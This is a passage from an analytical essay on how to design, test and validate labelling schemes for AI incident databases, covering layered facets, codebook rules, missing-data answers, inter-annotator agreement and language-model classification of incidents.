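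Technical cause may be the facet developers want most, but public evidence for it is the weakest. GMF annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" to show how certain they are. In the first 41 incidents, 49% of labels were known and 51% potential. An average incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, so goals and methods also made up about 49% of the labels. Pittaras and McGregor say that goals are nearly always known, and methods often are. If every goal and method were known, they would account for all the known labels, and every failure cause would be only potential. The actual split may have been less extreme, but a table of causes based on these labels should separate known causes from potential ones.

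Technical and organisational causes should be separate facets so that annotators don't have to choose between them. Organisational cause is no easier to establish than technical cause, but leaving it out would bias the database towards technical explanations, because annotators would have no other kind of cause to record. At Kenwood, the evidence about procedure eventually became better than the evidence about the software.

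Annotators should probably label autonomy only when the reports describe who could approve or stop the system's action. The label is valuable to a developer deciding whether to add an approval step, but it adds little to the description of the system when the only recorded detail is that a chatbot gave bad advice.

### A layered design

These differences make a layered scheme more practical than a uniform questionnaire. Its base is a short set of facts recorded for every incident: the date, the country, the system and its purpose, the developer and deployer, the sector, the people reported harmed, any reported deaths or injuries, and the sources. These facts can be wrong or missing, but they can be checked against a source without applying a theory. Annotators should copy each fact as the sources give it and name the source of any disputed fact.

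The next layer contains judged facets that most users need, such as the types of harm, whether each was realised, and whether anyone intended it. For each answer, annotators state their confidence and link to the supporting passage. Two confidence levels, as in GMF, are enough to begin with, because finer distinctions, such as 70% against 80% certainty, would only give annotators something else to disagree about. GMF annotators also explain their reasoning in comments, so a reviewer can tell whether they disagreed because they used different evidence or because they interpreted the same evidence differently.

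Recording doubt about a label lets analysts test how much a result depends on the uncertain records. Kumar and colleagues mark 113 of their 487 records as debatable on whether the agent itself acted. Among records where they decided that it did, 33% involved realised harm. The share is 32% without the debatable records, and it ranges from 27% to 42% if they assign every debatable record in whichever way lowers or raises the share most. Leaving out the debatable records therefore barely changes the result, but systematic mistakes in them could change it more. These bounds cover only doubts that the curators noticed.

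Specialist facets belong in a third layer, which annotators apply only to some incidents. CSET's question about the basis for discrimination, for example, applies only if there was differential treatment. Technical causes could be limited to incidents with an official investigation, a court finding or a detailed company report. Designers should fix this rule in advance, because famous or simple failures would probably be overrepresented if annotators filled in causes whenever they felt confident. Even with a fixed rule, the counts would describe only well-documented incidents.

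The last layer consists of derived fields, which software calculates from the other answers so that annotators never enter them. For example, the OECD status is "incident" if at least one harm was realised and "hazard" if harm was only plausible. A rule can also group detailed labels into broad ones. Kumar and colleagues' software sorts free-text descriptions of how each event began into eight families. The software also helps match records to a list of security risks for agents from OWASP, a software security organisation. Of the 451 records within that list's scope, 175 have only labels that the rules assigned, and curators overrode the rules in five.

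Derived fields are consistent because the same answers always produce the same value, but errors in the answers carry over. If an annotator misses an injury, the severity level will be wrong too. Rules can also leave many events without a specific label, as with the 113 event descriptions in the registry that ended up in the family "other". Designers should store the original answers and the reason for each derived label, as the registry does, so that they can correct a rule without rereading the articles.

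### The case against a large mandatory core

A scheme should not make every facet compulsory, even though complete data are easier to compare. When the reports don't support any answer, annotators who have to give one will guess, and their guesses then look the same as established facts.

Adding facets also adds a lot of work. Perset and colleagues count 70 criteria in CSET's scheme. Two annotators applying all of them to the AIID's 1,460 incidents would have to give 204,400 answers. In 2024, neither CSET's scheme nor GMF covered even a third of the database. The number of questions may explain this, but so may money or changing priorities. Whatever the reason, a statistic about the whole database requires answers for every incident or for a random sample of them.

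Longer forms also make it more likely that a record contains an error. If annotators answered each facet correctly 95% of the time and the errors were independent, only about 23% of records with 29 facets would be completely correct, compared with about 70% of records with seven. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors tend to cluster in difficult records.

Perset and colleagues make seven of their 29 criteria mandatory, to streamline reporting and leave room for extra detail. The seven are the title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and harm type. A small mandatory core is a good idea, but these are the wrong criteria for consistent labelling. Three of them require difficult judgements (relation, severity and harm type), while the date, the country, the name of the system and the organisations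 behind it are optional. Submitters may not know those facts, but the form could accept "not reported". Governments that adopt the framework can make more criteria mandatory, and the optional facts listed here would be the obvious ones to add.

A serious argument against optional facets is that an empty field could mean that the answer was no, that the sources lacked the information, or that nobody looked. If annotators recorded an organisational cause only when it was striking, the database would show fewer organisational causes than appear in its sources, and nobody could tell how many were missing. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by making their main fields mandatory and allowing "unknown" as an answer.

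Designers can keep that advantage with a small core. Annotators must answer every core question, but they can choose "not reported" if the sources are silent, "disputed" if the sources conflict, and "cannot decide" if the facts are clear but the codebook isn't. For specialist facets, the software should fill in "not assessed" or "not applicable". Frequent "not reported" answers suggest that a facet needs better sources, while frequent "cannot decide" answers suggest that it needs better rules.

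Answers of "unknown" can be informative. If public reports about agents never mention which tools a system could use, a regulator has a reason to require companies to disclose them. But annotating a random sample can reveal this omission just as well as annotating 487 records, with much less work.

### The Kenwood case, facet by facet

The table below applies the layered scheme to the Kenwood case. "Fact" means that the reports leave something unknown or disputed. "Rule" means that only a codebook rule, not more reporting, would settle the question.

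| Facet | Label | What remains open | Source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and place | 20 October 2025; Baltimore County, Maryland | Nothing | None |
| System | Software that searches camera images for guns | Nothing | None |
| Developer; deployer | Omnilert; Baltimore County Public Schools | Nothing | None |
| Sector | Education | Whether the police response adds law enforcement | Rule |
| Harmed party | The student (known) | Whether his friends or the school community also count | Fact and rule |
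| Loss of liberty | Yes (known) | Nothing | None |
| Psychological harm | Yes (known from the family's account) | How long the effects will last | Fact |
| Physical harm | No injury reported | Whether having guns pointed at him is enough | Rule |
| Discrimination | Disputed | Investigators found no evidence of racial bias, but his grandfather rejects their conclusion | Fact |
| Realised or possible | Liberty and distress realised; death or gunshot injury possible | How close the police came to firing | Fact |
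| Intent to harm | None reported | Nothing, if the question is about using the system to cause harm | None |
| Technical cause | False detection of a gun (known) | Whether the hand's position, the lighting or the bag's colour mattered most | Fact |
| Organisational cause | The principal missed the cancellation (known); the alert procedure contributed (potential) | Whether a better procedure would have prevented the call | Fact |
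| Autonomy | People decided whether to involve the police (known) | Whether to label the alert or the police response | Rule |
| OECD status (derived) | Incident | Nothing | None |
| Severity (derived) | No death or reported injury | How much weight to give distress and detention | Rule |
| Agent fields | Not applicable | Nothing | None |

The false detection and the missed cancellation now appear side by side, so both the developer and the school official can find the case. The table also separates two disputes that a single "main harm" label would confuse. The first is about what happened, namely whether racial bias played a part. The second is about whether the physical harm category should include pointing a gun at somebody, which the designers can settle for every future incident with one sentence in the codebook.

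Each judged label also needs the date of its latest source, so that an editor can tell an annotator's mistake from a label that was correct when the annotator chose it. For example, until the inspector general's findings came out, the correct label for the principal's part in the organisational cause would have been "not reported".

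## How should categories and instructions be written so that annotators choose alike?

In the Kenwood case, five facets still had questions that only a codebook rule could settle, such as whether pointing a gun at somebody counts as physical harm. Annotators can seldom answer such questions from a category's name, so they can all accept "physical harm" as a sensible category and still disagree about what it covers.

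### The parts of a codebook entry

A useful category entry has a definition, lists of what counts and what doesn't, a borderline example with its answer, and a rule for choosing between that category and the most similar one when both seem to fit.

A category's definition should state the minimum that qualifies. In CSET's scheme, as Hoffmann and Frase describe it, any physical injury is a tangible harm, even scraped skin. Some people would set a higher threshold, but this one is clear to annotators. Exclusions are most useful for cases that the category's name seems to cover. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, sorts incidents by how the harm came about and limits "misuse" to people who intend harm. This excludes a student who gets a chatbot to do his homework, even though he is misusing it in the everyday sense.

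Borderline examples work well in sets that differ by a single fact, because annotators can see which fact changes the answer. Hoffmann and Frase describe a self-driving car that runs a red light because the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, harm has occurred. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, the event is a near miss. If the junction is empty, the event is an issue, because the same fault could hurt somebody later.

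An entry also needs a rule about evidence. Allmendinger and colleagues require a direct quote from the source to support every label. They took their categories from published frameworks and wrote only the decision rules, which suggests that a new database may need better instructions for existing categories more than it needs new ones.

None of the AI incident studies described here varied one part of an entry while keeping the rest the same, so nobody knows how much each part contributes. Examples may not always be necessary, since the outside engineer who matched all 20 of Bajaj's labels had only the definitions and the incident descriptions. But he marked his confidence as "medium" on three incidents, all on the boundary between two classes, so asking pilot annotators for their confidence is an easy way to find borderline examples.

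Someone who didn't write the instructions should also proofread them. Annotators using CSET's scheme record whether an incident was a test by developers in operational conditions, meaning conditions close to real use. Under the definition on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, the answer is "yes" if the developers ran the test in *controlled* conditions, but a later sentence makes the answer "no" for the same conditions. An annotator who followed the instructions literally would also have to answer "maybe" for a test in operational conditions, because it fits neither "yes" nor "no". This looks like a copying error, and trained annotators probably worked around it, but a new annotator or a language model might not.

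### A draft entry for misuse and inadequate oversight

Annotators can easily confuse misuse with inadequate oversight because someone could often have stopped the malicious user. Hoffmann defines misuse as using an AI system to cause harm, contrary to its developer's intentions, and failures of human oversight as harm from the failure of "human-machine-teams". The draft rules below are based on these definitions and have not been tested.

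| Part | Misuse | Inadequate oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Somebody used the system to deceive, coerce or otherwise harm others, in a way its developer did not intend | A law, policy or procedure required a human check on the system. Nobody made the check, somebody made it badly, or somebody overlooked its result, and the harm probably would not have happened otherwise |
| Counts | Cloning a person's voice to get money from a relative | A lawyer files a chatbot's invented citations without the checking that the court requires |
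| Does not count | Careless use; systems built to cause harm, which have their own category | A commentator's opinion that an extra check would have helped |
| Borderline: a user requests a fake nude image of a classmate, and a moderator who must review such requests approves it | Yes | Yes |
| Borderline: a fraudster clones a director's voice, and an employee skips the call-back required before a payment | Yes | No, because the call-back is a check on payments, not on the AI system |
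| Precedence | Answer both questions. If a table allows only one cause, use misuse, because the deliberate act came first | Give way to misuse in such tables |
| Sources silent | "Not reported" if they don't establish what the person intended | "Not reported" if they don't mention whether a check was required |

The Kenwood incident gets a "no" for misuse and a "yes" for inadequate oversight, because the principal overlooked the result of a check. If the definition of inadequate oversight had covered only missing checks, the second answer would have been "no", since three officials reviewed the alert.

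The oversight category applies only if a law, policy or procedure called for the check. Somebody could have prevented almost any misuse, so without this limit the category would also take in incidents that belong elsewhere. An annotator with high expectations of technology companies would then answer "yes" far more often than one with low expectations.

Because intent is hard to judge from outside a company, Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default makes annotators agree, but it counts every poorly documented case as unintentional harm. A "not reported" option is just as easy to apply and keeps those cases separate.

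### One primary label or several?

If each incident has a single primary label, the category counts add up to the number of incidents, and readers can compare shares without worrying about overlap. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, one incident can involve several of 13 types of harm, so the counts overlap and can't be added together.

Causes often occur together. Hoffmann notes that people frequently attack AI systems to misuse them, and that software errors and failures of oversight can happen at the same time. Atherton and McGregor likewise treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways to look at an incident.

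It is better for annotators to answer yes or no for each category and for software to derive the primary label from those answers by the rule of precedence. However, under the draft rule, the moderator's mistake would never appear in a table of primary causes, so the database should also publish the number of "yes" answers for each cause.

Annotators who answer separately for each category still need a threshold for assigning it. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, annotators assigned every category that the recorded actions "clearly supported". They may have differed on what counted as clear, which could partly explain why their sets of categories seldom matched exactly. A threshold such as "a source states it, or describes an action that meets the definition" is more tedious to read but leaves less to judgement.

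### Answers for when no category fits

"None", "unknown", "not applicable" and "other" have different meanings, though they can all look like ways to skip a question. The table uses the question "On what basis did the system treat people differently?"

| Answer | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The sources address the question, and the answer is that nothing applies | An audit found no difference in treatment |
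| Unknown, or "not reported" | The sources don't contain the answer | A report mentions unequal treatment but not which groups it affected |
| Not applicable | The question doesn't arise | A warehouse robot damaged a shelf |
| Other | The answer is known but has no category | The system treated people differently by their phone model |

If annotators use one answer for all of these, nobody can separate them later. Suppose 20 of 100 incidents involved an injury, 50 didn't, and the sources for the other 30 have no information on injuries. The injury rate is 29% among incidents with a known answer, but it falls to 20% if the 30 unknowns are counted as "none". The MIT tracker has a similar problem because its lowest severity level, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader can't tell a trivial injury from no injury.

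CSET's AI Incident Database chart for the basis of differential treatment lists "none", "other" and "unclear" separately. But CSET's scheme uses "maybe" for two different answers. In one field it means that the sector is unknown, and in another it covers systems that are hard to classify as AI or ordinary automation. The first should be labelled "not reported" and the second "cannot decide".

The use of "other" also needs monitoring. *Annotation Design Pipeline* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, warns that "other" can grow to 20–40% of labels in a poorly designed scheme, because categories are missing, boundaries are unclear, or annotators want to save time. It recommends requiring annotators to explain each "other" in writing, so that designers can see which categories to add.

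Atherton and McGregor are stricter about the AIID's tags for people and organisations, and tell editors not to use "Unknown" at all. If nobody knows who ran a scam, the editor tags "scammers", and if even the role is uncertain, the editor leaves the tag out. This makes sense for a list of actors, where "Unknown" would look like a single actor responsible for many incidents. But a blank is ambiguous, and a separate status field with the value "not reported" would fix that without creating a false actor.

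### One incident, several, or a hazard?

Someone has to decide what each record covers before annotators label anything. If one editor opens a single record for a series of similar crashes and another opens twelve, their counts will differ even if the annotators agree on every label.

In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor have AIID editors ask five questions. Is there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the harm? Was there harm or near harm? Is the evidence adequate? Editors answer the third question with the "but-for" test, judging whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system.

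| What the sources describe | What the editor does |
|---|---|
| A regulator investigates a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance | Adds the notice to the existing incident |
| A bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer | Records an incident, because it is near harm |
| A lawyer catches a chatbot's invented citation before filing | Usually treats it as a product error or an issue |
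| Researchers show that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack | Records an issue |
| A company's AI programme exposes staff data through ordinary access controls | Leaves it out, because AI didn't cause the exposure |
| The same system harms somebody else in much the same way | Considers a "variant" |

A variant is a separate event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If the system in either event is unknown, the guide recommends linking the records as "related" instead. Editors can open a full new incident when treating an event as a variant would hide something important, such as a different location or official response. That exception is reasonable, but two editors could easily apply it differently, so the guide recommends that they leave a note.

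In 2024, Paeth and colleagues described the cases that make such rules necessary. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. It is unclear when the problematic parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, and each family's experience could be a separate incident. Under the 2026 guide, editors date a continuing episode by its earliest documented harm. Separate incidents are usually preferable when victims, dates or mechanisms are independently documented and useful to search for, but editors could disagree about what is useful, and therefore about how many records to create.

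Disinformation campaigns raise the same difficulty. Paeth and colleagues list several that journalists covered as long-running operations, and one deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, that had enough coverage for its own record. The guide now allows both a record for the whole campaign and a record for an event within it, if each is well documented and useful. This helps people find the event, but anyone who adds up the records will count it twice. Under the guide, editors link the two as related incidents, but that label also covers events that only share an actor. A specific "part of" link would let software exclude the smaller event from totals.

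Harm to society is even harder to classify. One AIID incident concerns YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more election fraud content to people who already doubted the result. No identifiable person was clearly harmed, but in 2024 the editors chose to include such cases. Under the 2026 guide, a source that reports only a statistical disparity, without identifiable events, should be classified as an issue. The same facts about YouTube might therefore be classified differently today.

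No rule will remove all uncertainty. Paeth and colleagues point out that companies may lose or destroy the relevant logs, and that nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. When the boundary of a record is unclear, the guide tells editors to save the report and ask for a review, which is better than guessing.

Designers can test whether editors agree on the boundaries between incidents by giving two editors the same reports and checking whether each editor put each pair of reports in the same incident. Fifty reports make 1,225 pairs. Suppose one editor puts ten of the reports into a single incident, the other splits those ten into two groups of five, and both keep the remaining 40 separate. They disagree on only 25 pairs, so raw agreement is 98%. But of the 45 pairs that at least one editor joined, both joined only 20, or 44%. The lower figure is the useful one because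 almost any two reports in a large database are about different events, and the pairs that both editors keep separate inflate raw agreement.

### Draft, pilot, revise, and test again

Hoffmann and Frase recommend applying a new scheme to representative incidents, assessing the results, refining the definitions and repeating the process. In a pilot, at least two people should label the same records without talking to each other. The designers then look for pairs of categories that the annotators confuse. In an invented pilot, two annotators each choose one primary cause for 100 incidents.

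| | B: misuse | B: oversight | B: system error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misuse | 28 | 10 | 2 |
| A: oversight | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| A: system error | 1 | 2 | 32 |

The two annotators disagree on 24 incidents, and in 18 of those the disagreement is between misuse and oversight, so rewriting the definition of system error would help very little. Before discussing each of the 18, each annotator should write down the passage they relied on and their reason. If one of them overlooked a sentence, the codebook may be fine. If both cite the same sentence and draw different conclusions, the codebook needs a rule for choosing between the two categories, and the incident can become the borderline example.

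The revised codebook then needs to be tested on a fresh sample. Annotators remember the cases they argued about, and designers write rules to fit those cases, so a second test on the same records will overstate how consistently annotators can apply the codebook. New annotators also help, because people who took part in the discussions may follow agreements that nobody wrote down. Ranganathan and colleagues followed most of this cycle with their Microsoft incidents, but their final check may have overlapped with the pilot. The five engineers' shares add up to almost the whole dataset, including the pilot incidents. If the 31 incidents in the check came from the whole dataset, about six would have been in the pilot.

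*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates the cycle of drafting, testing and revising categories for AI agent failures. The software drafts a list of failure types from logs of an agent's work, and four language models use the list to label five new logs. The software keeps a record of decision rules, examples and pairs of categories that are confused with each other. If the average kappa on broad failure areas is below 0.75, it merges, adds or renames categories and repeats the labelling, for up to five rounds.

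Using new logs each time is good practice, but five logs is a very small sample, and stopping at the first success makes it easier for a poor scheme to pass by chance. A poor scheme with a 20% chance of passing each round would have a 67% chance of passing at least one of five rounds, even if the edits between rounds did nothing. Designers should fix the size of the last test in advance and report its result whatever it is. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that passing shows only that annotators can apply the categories consistently, not that the categories are correct.

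### CSET's two annotators

CSET put more work into consistency than most AI incident projects. After its two annotators labelled an incident, colleagues reviewed the labels, and staff checked a random selection before publication. CSET reports on its project page that it developed its scheme and applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and has since stopped.

The scheme breaks difficult judgements into smaller ones. Before deciding whether harm was to be expected, for example, annotators answer eight questions about the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects and whether the incident was a controlled test. Paeth and colleagues, whose team included one of the scheme's designers, report that these questions reduced variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

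Much of the remaining disagreement was about intangible harm, whereas annotators identified death most consistently. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might see distress to the referee or the fans. CSET stopped asking annotators to separate intangible harm that had occurred from intangible harm that might occur, because the distinction was unclear and the reports often lacked the detail needed to make it.

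A search found no agreement figure from CSET, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The claim is believable because it comes from people who did the work and admit that the problem remained. But without figures from before and after, other designers can't tell whether eight extra questions per incident were worth the time. The AI Incident Database has separate pages for individual annotators, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, which suggests that it stored their labels separately. If those labels survive, anyone with access could still calculate kappa for every field.

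### Changing only the vocabulary

An experiment that Cemri and colleagues published in July 2026 provides the clearest evidence that category wording matters. Four software engineering experts had labelled the failures in 117 logs of AI agents at work, using a handmade list of 20 categories. Four language models then labelled the same logs twice with the same instructions, once using the handmade list and once using 29 categories that software had written from logs. Their agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, rose from 0.52 with the handmade list to 0.68 with the software-written one.

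The experts had used the handmade list, which should have given it an advantage. The new list was also longer, so the gain didn't come from having fewer choices. The new list's categories are narrower and more concrete. The handmade list has "tool output misinterpretation", while the new one has separate entries for misreading an image or recording and for extracting the wrong passage of text. Annotators may find it easier to recognise a specific mistake than an abstract type.

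This result may not apply to incident databases, because the annotators were language models and they read complete logs instead of news reports. The kappas measure agreement on only three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system failures), and agreement with the experts on the 20 detailed categories was about 0.34 even under the full procedure. The new list scored 0.68 when a failure area counted if any one of the four models marked it, but 0.50 when at least two had to mark it. The two lists also differ in length, wording and detail, so the experiment can't show which difference helped.

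Designers could run the same test with people at modest cost by giving two groups of annotators the same incidents but different versions of one facet. Nobody seems to have done this for AI incidents.

### How agreement can rise without better labels

The easiest way to raise agreement is to merge the categories that people confuse. In the invented pilot, raw agreement is 76% and kappa is 0.64. If the designers merge misuse and oversight into "human causes", raw agreement rises to 94% and kappa to 0.87, although neither annotator has interpreted any incident differently. The merged category is also much less useful. A company might respond to misuse by blocking accounts and to poor oversight by training staff, and it can't choose between these responses if it knows only that an incident had "human causes".

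Merging two labels is reasonable when no user would act differently depending on the distinction, or when the sources almost never give enough information to make it, as CSET found with possible and actual intangible harm. Otherwise it is safer to keep the narrow labels and publish only the broad totals until agreement improves, because splitting a broad label later means going back to the sources. *Annotation Design Pipeline* suggests labelling one level finer than seems necessary. For an incident database, the extra detail has to be weighed against the annotators' time, since a distinction they can only guess at isn't worth storing.

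Discussion can also raise agreement without improving the codebook. Jiao and colleagues had their coders discuss disagreements until they settled on final labels, but they correctly reported the agreement measured before these discussions.

In Cemri and colleagues' experiment, the language models could revise their labels after seeing each other's reasons. Afterwards, pairs of models agreed on the detailed categories with kappas from 0.59 to 0.79, but each model's agreement with the experts was only 0.30 to 0.33. The gap exists partly because the new list wasn't designed to reproduce the experts' categories. Even so, a designer who saw only the models' agreement with each other would greatly overestimate how dependable the detailed labels were.

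One round of discussion raised agreement with the experts on the broad failure areas from 0.56 to 0.73 when an area counted only if at least two models marked it. But whenever annotators settle a case by discussion, they should write down the rule they used, because later annotators won't have heard the discussion.

### Storing disagreement

Some researchers in language technology think that reducing disagreement is often the wrong aim. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that it is a myth that every example has one correct label, and that disagreement can reveal an ambiguous text or a badly defined category. They were also sceptical of ever more detailed guidelines, which can force annotators to agree by suppressing reasonable interpretations. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank argued that researchers should treat such variation as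 information when they build and evaluate language technology, not just as noise to remove. Researchers have since trained models on each annotator's labels instead of the majority label.

The football camera case supports their view. If the codebook said that embarrassment isn't harm, annotators would agree, but the database would no longer show that reasonable people had seen the case differently. A single final label would also hide any consistent tendency for annotators from one country or profession to see harm where others didn't.

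Public statistics need one written rule for when a harm counts. A regulator counting the incidents that caused psychological harm this year needs a figure that is comparable with last year's. If each annotator uses a personal threshold, the figure changes whenever the staff changes. A written rule may exclude harms that some people care about, but they can read it and object, which is harder when the threshold is unwritten.

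These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a database can store every annotator's original label and also publish one final label chosen by a stated rule. Researchers can then study the disagreements, and the official count stays comparable. Storing the original labels takes little extra work once two people have labelled a record. The database also has to store each annotator's reason, because some disagreements are mistakes rather than legitimate differences of opinion. If one annotator missed the paragraph about an injury, the disagreement results from that oversight and not from the incident itself.

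Two annotators also reveal very little about how opinion divides. If the public were evenly split on whether the football camera caused harm, two people picked at random would disagree half the time. With an 80 to 20 split, they would still disagree 32% of the time, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of how the public is split. Two trained staff members at one institution also aren't a random sample of the public. Database maintainers who want to measure differences in values should ask a larger and more varied group about a small set of contested incidents, and use their ordinary pairs of annotators to identify those incidents.

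## Can language models classify incidents reliably and correctly?

Two people can't label every record in a database that adds thousands of incidents a year, so the OECD's monitor and the MIT tracker use language models instead. In several studies, a model agreed with people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. This agreement suggests that models can apply a scheme fairly consistently. It is weaker evidence that their labels are correct, because the people in these studies sometimes disagreed widely, worked from the same incomplete text as the model, or revised their labels after seeing the model's answers.

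### How the MIT tracker labels an incident

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how the software he built for the tracker worked in April 2025:

1. The software sends the AIID's raw reports about an incident to Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic.
2. The model summarises the incident, lists the reported harms, and assigns the MIT labels for risk domain, subdomain and cause.
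3. In a separate request, the model receives only structured facts about those harms and rates their severity in ten categories, such as physical harm and financial loss.
4. The software stores a short justification for every label and a confidence rating for the incident.

Mylius rated severity in a second request, based on the list of harms from the first, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong labels. Without the commentary, an angrily worded article and a neutral one about the same injury are more likely to get the same rating. But the second request can't recover a fact that the first one missed. If the list of harms for the Kenwood case mentioned the handcuffs but not the guns, the severity rating would not reflect the most dangerous part of the incident.

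Mylius estimated from spot checks that the language model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. Two points is the distance from the lowest level to the middle on the tracker's current five-level scale. Some ratings were much further off, sometimes because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. Differences were more common for qualitative harms than for quantities.

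The stored justifications help reviewers find mistakes. The OECD's monitor publishes similar ones. In its record *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), the model's justification for the label "incident" is that the chatbot's responses had "directly contributed" to users' mental health problems. Since the record is about lawsuits, a reviewer can check whether the justification presents an allegation as an established fact. But a model can also generate a plausible justification for a wrong label, so a reviewer still has to compare the justification with the source.

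### Has the promised validation study appeared?

Mylius planned a further study to validate the labels, but so far only a pilot has appeared, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten incidents, following the same instructions as the models. They then settled their disagreements, and the researchers compared eight models' labels with this consensus.

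The reviewers agreed poorly with one another on severity, with a kappa of 0.31, weighted so that large disagreements count more than small ones. They agreed better on the risk level under the EU's AI Act, at 0.56. Several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on severity, risk domain and cause. But four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on AI Act levels less often than expected by chance.

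The researchers then had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With these added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every facet. But the clarifications were written to fix errors on the same ten incidents, so the result doesn't show how well the new prompt would work on others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges this and plans to set aside some human-labelled incidents for later tests.

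Ten incidents is also a very small sample. On facets with one label per incident, a single changed label moves the share of matches by ten percentage points. The result for cause is less sensitive to a single change because each incident has three causal labels, and every model did comfortably better than the reviewers had with each other. But the share of matches doesn't correct for chance, and chance matches are common on one of those labels, which records whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Of the 988 incidents for which the AI Incident Database displays the tracker's labels, 958 are labelled "post-deployment".

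The larger study had not appeared by early December 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page still described the model's agreement with experts as comparable to the agreement between two experts, with an "article forthcoming". According to the tracker's main page, *How is AI harming us?*, a systematic validation study has not yet been completed. This is the safer summary of the evidence.

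The tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents, and a company called Arcola AI now runs the software. The tracker rates 13 types of harm, but the pilot covered only the original ten, so there is no published agreement figure for psychological harm, epistemic harm, or child sexual exploitation and abuse. The Initiative also planned to relabel the whole database with a better model and prompt, but it isn't clear from either page whether it has.

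### How models compare with people in other studies

Other researchers have tested models on related tasks. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* uses GPT-5-mini to sort responses to incidents, such as lawsuits and product withdrawals, into 32 types. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tests Claude 3.5 Haiku on the two questions about vehicles and chatbots. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) uses a model to identify which work tasks were exposed to AI in each incident.

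In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) had three models decide whether incidents involved overreliance, meaning that people relied on an AI system without adequate checks. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a model to label AI risks in British companies' annual reports. Annual reports aren't incident records, but labelling them similarly involves choosing among overlapping risk categories.

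| Study | Sample | Agreement between people | Agreement of model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | 300 records | Kappa 0.76 | Kappa 0.84 and 0.88 |
| *A pragmatic classification framework*, vehicles | 3 raters | Kappa 0.56 | Kappa 0.69 |
| *A pragmatic classification framework*, chatbots | 4 raters | Kappa 0.68 | Kappa 0.81 |
| *The Quiet Path* | 100 incidents | Kappa 0.89 | Kappa 0.76, then 0.97 with a new prompt |
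| Ibrahim and colleagues | 100 incidents | One coder only | Kappa 0.53 |
| Jaworski and Sutton, risk type | 474 passages | One annotator only | Jaccard 0.33 |

Agreement on some categories was much lower than the average. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the two human annotators had a kappa of only 0.17 for measures against conflicts of interest. One found such measures in three records and the other in eight, with one record in common. The model's kappa was 0.85 with the second annotator but 0.21 with the first. It clearly applied the category more like the second annotator did, but we can't tell from agreement figures whose interpretation was right.

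The monitoring results come from a single run, with three comparisons between the model and a person for vehicles and four for chatbots. One of the chatbot comparisons gave a perfect kappa of 1.0, and the researchers suspect label leakage, meaning the model's answers may have reached the rater. The overall score also hides weaker agreement on whether the harmful event had occurred in the vehicle cases. On that question, the model's average kappa with people was 0.51, against 0.80 between people. The model's instructions were to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt, which could lower agreement on this question without affecting the overall score, because that score treats both answers as no match.

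Ibrahim and colleagues' description of their sample doesn't fit their results. They say they sampled 50 incidents that all three models had labelled as overreliance and 50 others, but their table gives the models' positive rate as 37%, the same as the human coder's. The reported accuracy of 0.78 means 22 disagreements in 100 incidents. If the models had marked 50 incidents and the coder 37, the counts would differ by 13, so the number of disagreements would have to be odd. Either the description or the table is therefore wrong.

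If the table is right, the coder found overreliance in 11 of the 63 incidents that the models had not given that label. Across the whole database, the models labelled 147 of 1,339 incidents as overreliance. If the sample's rates held there, about 103 of those labels would be correct, but the models would have missed about 208 other cases. They would have found about a third of the true cases, compared with the 70% reported for the sample. This estimate is rough because the sampling is unclear, but it shows how a sample with extra positives can overstate the share of true cases that a model finds.

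### Is a model good enough if it agrees as well as people do?

*A pragmatic classification framework* calls agreement between people the "achievable ceiling" for a model, because if trained people disagree about a fifth of the records, nobody can expect a model to agree with all of them on more than the other four fifths. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* similarly concludes that the model's differences from each annotator are within the normal variation between people.

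This is a reasonable argument for replacing a human annotator with a model when the database would otherwise have only one annotator. The labels would probably be about as reliable as before and much cheaper, but they might still not be good enough to publish.

Models can match human agreement more easily when human annotators agree less with each other. In the MIT pilot, models passed on severity, where human annotators had a kappa of only 0.31, and had the most trouble with the AI Act levels, where the annotators agreed more. If designers accept any model that matches human agreement, the facets with the worst instructions will be the easiest to automate.

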